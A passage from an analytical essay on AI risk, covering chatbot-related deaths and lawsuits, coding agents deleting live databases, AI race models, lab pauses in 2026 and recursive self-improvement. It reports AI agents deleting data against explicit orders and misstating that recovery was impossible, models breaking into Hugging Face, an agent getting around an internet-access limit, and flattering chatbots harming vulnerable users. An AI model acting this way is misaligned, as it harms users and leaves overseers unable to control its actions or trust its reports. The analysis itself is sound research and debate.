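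Some cases don't involve a mental-health crisis. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that on 27 October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for reducing her seizure medicine. If the allegation is true, she asked for a plan and received one, much as in the earlier example of the fasting plan. A chatbot could make this mistake even if it handled every conversation about suicide perfectly.

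### Coincidence or cause

A sceptic can accept every fact in these lawsuits and still doubt that chatbots harm people on balance. According to the World Health Organization, more than 700,000 people die by suicide each year, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have mentioned their despair to it, because people talk to it about most things. Thirty-three lawsuits, some of which do not involve a death, therefore cannot show that ChatGPT has raised the number of suicides.

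By the same arithmetic, the lack of a visible rise in suicides is only weak evidence that ChatGPT does not increase them. A 1 per cent increase among its users would mean 720 extra deaths a year, far more than all the lawsuits describe, but spread across so many countries that no national statistic would reveal them. If ChatGPT instead reduced suicides by 1 per cent, newspapers would not report on the 720 people who were alive because of it.

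Unlike a death rate, chat logs can establish that a particular person received encouragement or instructions shortly before he acted. A court may reasonably find that this contributed to a death. But the logs cannot show what he would have done that night without a chatbot, and they contain no information about people whom a conversation dissuaded.

To test whether a chatbot causes harm, researchers need similar groups of people who differ only in the chatbot they are given. No ethics committee would let them give suicidal people a flattering chatbot, but they could test a protection instead. OpenAI could turn on a new safeguard for a random half of its users a few months before the rest, and independent researchers could compare what happened to the two groups. The company already tries out updates on small groups of users, so it would be familiar with the method.

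By a standard formula, a trial would have to follow about 30 million people for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent fall in suicides. Only the largest AI companies have that many users, and they would need consent to link accounts to death records. A trial could be far smaller if it measured much more common outcomes, such as emergency hospital visits or scores on a depression questionnaire. Researchers could also question the same people every month to see whether heavy use comes before loneliness or after it.

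Trials of this sort can also find benefits. Researchers at Dartmouth College built a therapy chatbot called Therabot and tested it with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants either to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average, clearly more than among those who waited. A comparison with a waiting list cannot show that the chatbot works as well as a human therapist, and staff monitored the conversations and could step in. Still, the comparison is realistic for people who cannot afford a therapist or face a long wait for one.

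A chatbot's effect on its users seems to depend on its developer's decisions. In the Dartmouth study, a supervised chatbot designed for treatment helped people get better, while in the Stanford study, one that flattered people made them worse at settling a quarrel. These results weaken both the claim that chatbots harm people by nature and the defence that troubled users would have come to harm whatever the developer did.

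Premise 2 is weaker than the claim the sceptic disputes. It requires only that AI's failures harm some users, and a medicine that cures thousands can still injure a few. The experiments on flattery establish a small harm of this kind fairly securely. The logs make it plausible that chatbots have contributed to some deaths, but nobody has good evidence of how many, or of whether those deaths outnumber the people chatbots have helped.

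### Agents that act with the user's authority

Damage is much easier to trace to an AI when an agent does it, because the computer records each command. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, publicly described his trial of a coding agent made by Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and was able to restore it.

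PocketOS, the car-rental software firm, lost more because its agent also erased the recent backups. That agent guessed wrongly about what its command would affect, and a clearer instruction might have prevented the loss, but Lemkin's agent broke an order that was already explicit.

Both agents were using the customer's permissions. A computer blocks a stranger who tries to delete a database, but it can't detect that a user would object when an agent does so with the user's password. This is also the best argument for calling such accidents user error, as Amazon did after its outage, since a careful firm would not have given an agent so much access. But people buy agents so they don't have to approve each step, and an agent that must ask before doing most things doesn't save them much work.

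Even a low failure rate can add up to a substantial risk over many steps. If an agent took a destructive step once in 100,000, a programmer who had it take 200 steps a day would reach 50,000 in a working year and have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one such accident. That rate is hypothetical, and nobody has published a reliable real one. The known losses have mostly been data, working hours and customers' patience, and firms with separate backups have recovered quickly.

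The people exposed to this risk are no longer mainly programmers. In October 2026 OpenAI began adding autonomous agents called Dots to ChatGPT. In their new lawsuits, states already raise the danger of agents that act against a user's intentions, and Iowa has brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests its agents.

### How quickly companies corrected the faults

Replit's chief executive apologised within days and announced that the company would automatically separate customers' live databases from the ones its agent works on. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within about five days of beginning its release. No regulator had ordered either step. Both faults were embarrassing and easy to see, and OpenAI had an earlier version ready to restore.

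The faults that affected people in crisis took much longer to address. OpenAI had offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. In August 2025, the month the Raines sued, it acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. A week after the lawsuit, it set out a 120-day plan. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the plan included passing some conversations with distressed people to a slower model that applied the safety guidelines more consistently.

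By late October the company reported that unsatisfactory answers in such conversations had fallen by 65 to 80 per cent. It also added emotional reliance, and emergencies such as psychosis, to the standard safety tests for future models. It had written in May that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process, so this change came almost six months after it publicly identified the gap. The whole correction took about 17 months from the launch of GPT-4o.

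A flattering chatbot annoys millions of people at once, and they complain the same day. But a company may not learn that its chatbot has gradually failed a suicidal person until a lawyer contacts it, because the conversations are private. OpenAI's slower repair was voluntary only in a limited sense, because the company already faced a claim for damages when it announced most of these measures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found that experts ranked AI users among the people most vulnerable to AI's risks and developers among those most responsible for reducing them.

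A company can also loosen a voluntary measure. After the Raines sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, but Thubron reports that a month later it relaxed some restrictions on conversations about mental health. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI announced its improvements. His father alleges that when the boy asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone, and that it romanticised death. No court has tested that account, but if it is accurate, the improvements did not protect a user of the kind they were designed for.

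## Why self-interest may not protect the builders

OpenAI took more than a year to fix ChatGPT's answers to people in crisis, but the people in danger were its customers. A company should move faster when its own staff, money or survival are at stake. The people who build advanced AI don't want to be harmed by it, and they know more about its faults than an inspector would. If this makes them careful enough, premise 3 is false. Builders would already be keeping the risk at a level they can accept, and rules could only get in their way.

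Self-interest protects builders only if they judge the danger correctly, can be cautious without falling too far behind rivals who press on, and would bear most of the harm if things went wrong. Any one of these conditions can fail on its own.

### A builder aboard his own vessel

Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, had as strong a personal reason as almost any builder to get his product right, because he piloted it himself. On 18 June 2023 he was taking the company's submersible, Titan, toward the wreck of the Titanic when its carbon-fibre hull collapsed at a depth of about 3,350 metres, instantly killing him and the four people with him.

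According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), OceanGate never had anyone calculate how many dives the hull of its submersible, Titan, could survive. It kept using Titan without a proper inspection after incidents that had weakened it, and it left the hull exposed to the weather for months before the last expedition. The company was short of money, and it used firings and the threat of firings to keep staff from raising safety concerns. No outside body had registered, certified or inspected Titan.

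Rush had made the argument from self-interest himself. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations inspected the first version of the hull and found more than two dozen faults. heise's *Deadly Titanic dive* describes the recorded meeting that followed, in which Rush pointed out that he was the one who had to dive in the vessel. He also said an acoustic warning system would reveal any problem in good time. The company fired the director a few days later. OceanGate eventually replaced that hull, and the second one also had a monitoring system. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), that system recorded data in 2022 that the company should have analysed and acted on, but OceanGate did nothing.

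*Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws* (Fatimah, 2025) reports that a second federal investigation, by the National Transportation Safety Board, found that OceanGate had tested the vessel too little and did not know it was damaged. So Rush probably thought the vessel was safe and was not knowingly risking his life for money. Self-interest protects people only from dangers they believe in, and the confidence that leads someone to build an unusual vessel can also lead him to dismiss the person who finds faults in it.

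One accident cannot show how often this happens. Titan is famous because it failed, and to estimate a rate we would need to count everyone who has risked their life on their own invention, including those who were careful and survived. The Coast Guard notes that commercial submersibles had a strong safety record before Titan. Their operators followed established deep-sea protocols, though, so the record does not show how well self-interest would have protected them without those protocols. OceanGate was also a small company in which one man could overrule everyone else. OpenAI, like OceanGate, relies on a warning system, in its case reading its models' reasoning for signs of trouble. But its chief scientist has published his doubts about that system, whereas Rush dismissed doubts about OceanGate's.

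### When the most optimistic party decides

OceanGate's only decision-maker was wrong, but in an industry with several decision-makers, it may take only one of them to be wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses cases in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. It shows that the group will take harmful steps too often even if each member cares only about the common good.

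Suppose that releasing an AI model would do harm, with a true value of minus 1. Each company estimates this value with some error, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A company releases the model if its estimate is above zero, which requires overestimating the value by more than 1. A single company does this about 16 per cent of the time. If five companies judge independently, the chance that none of them releases the model is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 per cent, so at least one releases it about 58 per cent of the time. With ten companies, the figure is 82 per cent.

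The outcome in this example depends on the highest estimate, even though nobody is greedy and the five estimates are right on average. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

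Groups can protect themselves by deciding together. If the five companies acted only when a majority of them thought the release worthwhile, the chance of a mistake would fall from 58 to about 3 per cent. In 1974, without any law requiring it, a large group of American microbiologists similarly agreed to stop experiments that recombined DNA until they had discussed the dangers together. They kept to this until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. Their agreement counts in favour of voluntary restraint, though they were not holding back products worth billions of dollars.

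The 58 per cent figure assumes that the companies' errors are independent, which is unlikely in AI. The leading laboratories read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If they all made identical errors, five companies would be no more likely to go wrong than one. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who judge a project to be bad may never acquire the means to carry it out. Someone who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build is less likely to found a company to build it, so the companies able to do so may already lean toward optimism, which would make errors more likely.

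Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm historically, because churches and governments discouraged it so strongly. But this defence is harder to apply to AI companies, because their investors pay them to move first.

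### A race between teams that know the danger

Better judgement would not solve the whole problem. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which every team knows exactly how dangerous its own shortcuts are, but teams still take them.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone, the winner included. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so *e* measures how much a team minds losing. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if it is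 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. All of them are then in the same position, choose the same *s* and have the same chance of winning, 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because the AI works with probability *s*, and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. The gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
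- The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The cost is therefore ε/*n*.

As long as the gain is larger, each team keeps cutting. They stop when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or total safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and run a 50 per cent risk of disaster. Five teams choose one fifth and run an 80 per cent risk. Extra rivals make things worse because they leave the gain from a shortcut unchanged but reduce its cost. A team pays for its own recklessness only if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often.

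Both teams would have been better off with full precautions. Each would still have won half the time, with no danger of disaster, so the race would have been worth 0.5 to each. Without full precautions, it is worth only 0.25. The teams therefore run a higher risk than they would choose together, as premise 3 describes.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge tends to make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *e* is 1:

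| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak makes up for it by cutting corners. When all the teams know where they stand, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so closer races are more dangerous. Here *e* measures how much teams mind losing. However, if teams do not mind losing much and shortcuts matter a lot, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself. The result is still a concern for the AI industry because companies publish test scores with every new model, which helps competitors see where they stand.

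These percentages depend heavily on μ and *e*, which nobody has measured for AI companies, so they are not forecasts. Setting *e* to 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and few chief executives would say that about a disaster that could kill them. If *e* is 0.1 and μ is still 1, the formula gives total safety for up to ten teams. In that case, as the objection says, builders who fear death much more than losing would be careful without being told to. But if shortcuts also become ten times more useful, so that μ is 0.1, the risk with two teams returns to 50 per cent. The model is also optimistic in assuming that any team can have total safety if it is willing to go slowly, because today's developers do not know how to guarantee an AI system's behaviour at any speed.

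### Why a company might race at a loss

A company might even race when it expects to end up worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work. In the model, firms put a larger share of their resources into speed as the number of firms grows. Beyond a critical number, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

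Joining a dangerous race can be rational for a firm. Suppose there are two firms, and whichever builds AGI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 2 to a firm, and a catastrophe is worth −10 to each, whichever firm caused it. A firm that could decide for both would stop, because building AGI has an expected value of −1.6 (70 per cent of 2 minus 30 per cent of 10), while doing nothing is worth 0. But if its rival will go ahead regardless, a firm can expect −3 from staying out, since it still faces the risk of catastrophe and cannot win. If it competes and wins half the time, it can expect −2.3. Both firms reason this way, so both race, although each would prefer that neither did.

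The firm faces the risk of catastrophe whether or not it enters, so that risk doesn't affect its choice unless entering would increase it. In this example, the firm would do better to stay out if its entry raised the risk above about 36 per cent. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China, which are speeding up their investment while acknowledging that the result could be catastrophic.

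UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, says the model explains why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology. The model fits their behaviour, but so do simpler explanations. An executive may believe that his company is the most careful one and that the world is safer if it leads, or he may want the money. In the model, if one firm can convince the others that it is committed to going slowly, which takes more than a promise it can withdraw at any time, they should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off.

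### An experiment with 340 players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe rival it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe rival it earned 2, compared with 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know when it would end.

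The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything he had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which he had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on his group.

In a nine-round game with the 90 per cent maximum, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one chooses Unsafe once, he finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, so he can expect about 99 points. But if both choose Unsafe every time, they can expect only about 7 points each.

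Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data, which keeps researchers from fitting hypotheses to the results. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but detected no difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict who chose Unsafe, but it did not. Unsafe play in the 10 per cent group, which they added later, differed from the other two groups, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Unsafe play was more common at the higher risks according to a figure caption, but less common according to the discussion and the signs of the estimates.

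The paper's failed first prediction matters more for premise 3 than its title does. If personal danger makes people careful, players facing a 90 per cent maximum should have been more careful than those facing 60 per cent, but they were not. However, the study could have missed a small effect, and losing points in an online game is much less serious than losing one's company or life.

The paper's main finding is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. This finding comes from exploratory analyses the researchers ran after their predictions failed. In one version of the analysis, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. The effect was weaker in the statistical model they had registered in advance, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

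The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is even weaker. The effect appears only after a round in which both players chose Safe, and it is significant at the usual 0.05 level in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113) or in the registered model (p = 0.064). In a simpler version, players who were ahead, not behind, seemed slightly more inclined to choose Unsafe.

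Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limit and caution that the link between one player's choice and the other's next choice may not be causal. Some of the funding came from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. At most, the experiment suggests that people in a race watch their rival more closely than their own risk. The researchers then simulated players who copy whichever strategies earn the most. At a 10 per cent maximum risk, always choosing Unsafe did best, but at 90 per cent the best strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. The simulation suggests that a large enough personal risk can make caution the better strategy, provided the other side is cautious too.

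### Who bears the loss

A company with no rivals and perfect judgement could still take too much risk, because it keeps most of the profit from a decision while other people can bear much of the harm.

Suppose a company would earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model six months early, and that the early release adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, five times the gain. But the company cannot lose more than it owns. If it is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is $10 billion, so its directors need not be callous or mistaken about the odds to think the early release is a good decision. Courts could bring the company's interests closer to everyone else's by making it pay for smaller accidents, but they cannot collect $10 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion.

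The same gap appears when the builders' own lives are at stake. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) estimates that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. At that rate, the 8,000 builders imagined earlier would together pay $800 million to avoid that risk, which is about two weeks' revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The 340 million people in the United States would pay $34 trillion. Even if the builders are rich and value their lives at ten times the ordinary rate, they would stop paying for safety long before the public would want them to.

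Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if people care nothing for future generations. So the self-interest of a whole population, added together, is enough to justify more caution than builders would choose for their own sake.

Companies' public documents give a rough sign of which dangers they regard as their own. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment. Almost no company in the sample mentioned racing at the expense of safety, which experts had rated among the most severe risks.

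One would expect this if companies report the harms that could get them sued. But a company may manage a risk without writing about it, and the sample leaves out several leading developers because they are not publicly traded. OpenAI and Anthropic discuss misalignment often and in detail, so a lack of awareness cannot explain their conduct.

### Pauses, a shelved model and a dropped pledge

The laboratories' own conduct in 2026 became the best available evidence on premise 3. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic responded similarly to the intrusions by its own models, stopping outside cyber evaluations and suspending its riskier training environments for several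 weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

No law required these pauses, and idle training time is expensive, so self-interest and conscience clearly have some effect. But both companies acted after their models had broken into other organisations, and each decided for itself when it had done enough. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after naming it as the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk on its own scale. The company relied on restricted access and on training the public version to refuse advanced cyber requests.

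Later in September, after an agent in training got around a limit on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It then shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

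Of all these decisions, the shelved release counts most strongly against premise 3. OpenAI acted on its own tests, before that model had hurt any customer, and when it had good reason to impress investors. Bloomberg reported the same week that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Customers would have complained and sued, and a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in was already under way. Much of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI quickly, and self-interest should work best in such cases. Shelving a release also does not by itself reduce the risks of using a model inside the company.

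Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company wrote for itself, had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was supposed to hold even when it hurt the company, but the version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In the racing model, a leading team that knows its rivals' strength behaves similarly, taking only as much care as its lead allows.

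A respectable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the most advanced models end up in careless hands, and the world may be no safer. But anyone who makes this argument has accepted premise 3, because the argument makes a company's caution depend on what its rivals do. The change also shows how little a voluntary pledge can bind a company, since the company can rewrite it. Yet Anthropic was willing to hold back without the pledge, at least for a matter of weeks. It paused some of its work that summer and later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

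Employees have also spoken up. Staff of the leading AI companies signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the list, made on 28 July by a user of the code-sharing site GitHub (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of them signed anonymously. Signing takes little effort, and the list doesn't show how many colleagues declined. But some signatories were strikingly senior, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, who have a large say in how fast their own companies move. Their support for a joint statement suggests that none of them could slow the race acceptably alone.

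One signatory, the researcher Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic in September before his shares in the company had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone, NDTV reported that month. Leaving cost him money, but the company could carry on without him.

On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Letting evaluators in is a real concession, but it does not require a company to fall behind. Coordinating the pace would, and Amodei wanted the rest of the industry to take that step too.

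Three days later, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. This is the current form of the objection from self-interest, in which each company looks after its own product. That may work for faults a company can find in its own tests. But if Zuckerberg is wrong about the larger danger, the other companies' caution will not be enough, because one confident company with a capable model can take the step the rest decided against.

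Sceptics suspect that calls for a slower pace are self-interested, since a leading company gains if everyone has to stop where they are. Bueno de Mesquita, one of the economists behind the 2026 race model, partly agrees. He told UChicago Harris that such calls need not be public-minded, because a firm may want common limits simply to escape the pressure to match its rivals. That motive would support premise 3, because it implies that the firm is under such pressure. If the calls are only a tactic to hold competitors back, they are no evidence for the premise. We can't tell which motive a firm has from its statements alone.

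The completed pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic described in August lasted only weeks. A year-long pause by one company while its rivals moved ahead would be strong evidence that builders can restrain themselves.

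## Could a failure become a catastrophe that cannot be undone?

People were able to repair the damage that AI agents did in 2025 and 2026. PocketOS rebuilt its bookings, Hugging Face recovered from the break-in, and OpenAI could shelve a model it did not trust. Premise 4 is that as AI systems become more capable, a failure could be vast and irreversible for everyone, including their builders. The argument for it is that AI might improve faster than people can adapt their safeguards, the improved systems might resist correction, and nobody might be able to fix the first serious error. These three claims do not all have to hold in full, since a system that developed slowly could still resist correction.

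### When research feeds on itself

Good assumed in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. This follows only if improvements do not become harder to find too quickly. Forecasters often express this condition using *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far by people and machines doubles. Software is twice as efficient if it reaches the same level of ability with half the computing power.

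Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the number of chips stays the same. When the software becomes twice as efficient, those chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so effort grows in proportion to efficiency. The next doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one did, but twice as many researchers are there to do it. It therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

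times as long. If *r* is 1, the added difficulty and the added researchers cancel out. The table assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | The tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000 times) take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 months | 3 years |
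| 2 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 20 months |

A modest difference in *r* can determine whether a change takes a generation or less than four years.

### Which side of 1?

In practice, people still do much of the research and companies keep buying chips, so research effort does not depend only on efficiency. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and chips. It would if the product of three quantities were above 1: *r*, how much a gain in software efficiency improves a model, and how much an improved model adds to research effort.

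They put *r* at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure how good a model is with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent for the acceleration to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Even if Anthropic's staff are right that they now produce four times as much with AI, that is a gain of only 9 per cent a point.

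Doubling software efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. If each point raises research effort by 9 per cent, a doubling would raise effort by about half, whereas in the simple model it doubles effort. Without more people or chips, each doubling would then take about 35 per cent longer than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. If so, the loop would be even weaker.

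However, small changes in the inputs reverse this result. Estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency range from 2.5 times, for pretraining at the largest scale, to ten times, for all training stages combined. If research effort triples each year, the lower estimate gives an *r* of about 0.8 and the higher one about 2.1. At 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, which is below the 9 per cent average. The gain per point may also have risen recently. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought all of the fourfold gain, each of the last eight added 19 per cent.

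However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Total research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower *r* unless progress has also sped up. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's writers call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

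Anthropic's tests of its own models help explain how a company can automate a lot of research without a matching gain in speed. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it for a faster version. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But people had chosen the goal and the measure of success, and a computer can check a program's speed automatically.

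Agents also did well on an open problem in alignment, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People had again chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

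Anthropic found a clearer weakness when it tested its models' judgement. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had made a bad decision and asked the models what they would have done next. A second AI model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

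A bottleneck like this limits the overall speedup, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does half of a project 52 times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes slightly less than twice as fast. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the company had still found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, although by its own count AI was leading about a quarter of its research and development. Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and their co-authors also called the evidence for an explosion preliminary.

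The feedback loop therefore exists and is growing stronger, but nobody has shown that it can sustain itself. Some of the people closest to it expect that to change soon. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, estimates at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Pachocki also thinks self-improvement without human intervention is not far off, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

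### Dangerous speed without an explosion

If *r* stayed at 1.2, the simple formula would give infinitely many doublings in about four and a half years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford University, explains that this would not happen because each trip around the feedback loop takes some time, which he calls the generation time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the faster machines would need one year for the next, then six months, and so on, reaching infinitely many improvements after four years.

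The flaw is that the time each loop takes cannot fall to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines can take decades, and designing a better pretraining process takes months. Cleverer researchers might shorten these times a lot, but if any minimum remains, progress cannot become infinitely fast, however much each generation improves on the last. Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up as machines took over from people, settle at a faster steady rate, and then level off when it reached some other limit.

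This counts against a literal explosion, but it gives little reassurance about safety. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, a decade's worth of progress would happen every year. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it, and by then 15 years' worth of progress would have happened. Ord also shows that measurements over a short period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because weak returns at one stage can be followed by strong ones later.

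### Harder ideas and other brakes

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that predictions of runaway growth in machine intelligence need strong evidence, and that the usual arguments do not provide it. He argues that researchers find the easy ideas first, so further progress takes more work. For example, chip makers kept doubling the density of their chips on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only by increasing their research effort about 18-fold. A single slow step can also hold up all the others, and energy and materials are finite. In fields such as chess, enormous increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in performance.

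The technology writer Ramez Naam calculated in *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye* (2014) that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a machine only about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Naam also observed that a company such as Intel already resembles a superhuman intelligence, since thousands of its engineers use the latest computers to design better ones. Intel made steady progress for decades without causing an intelligence explosion.

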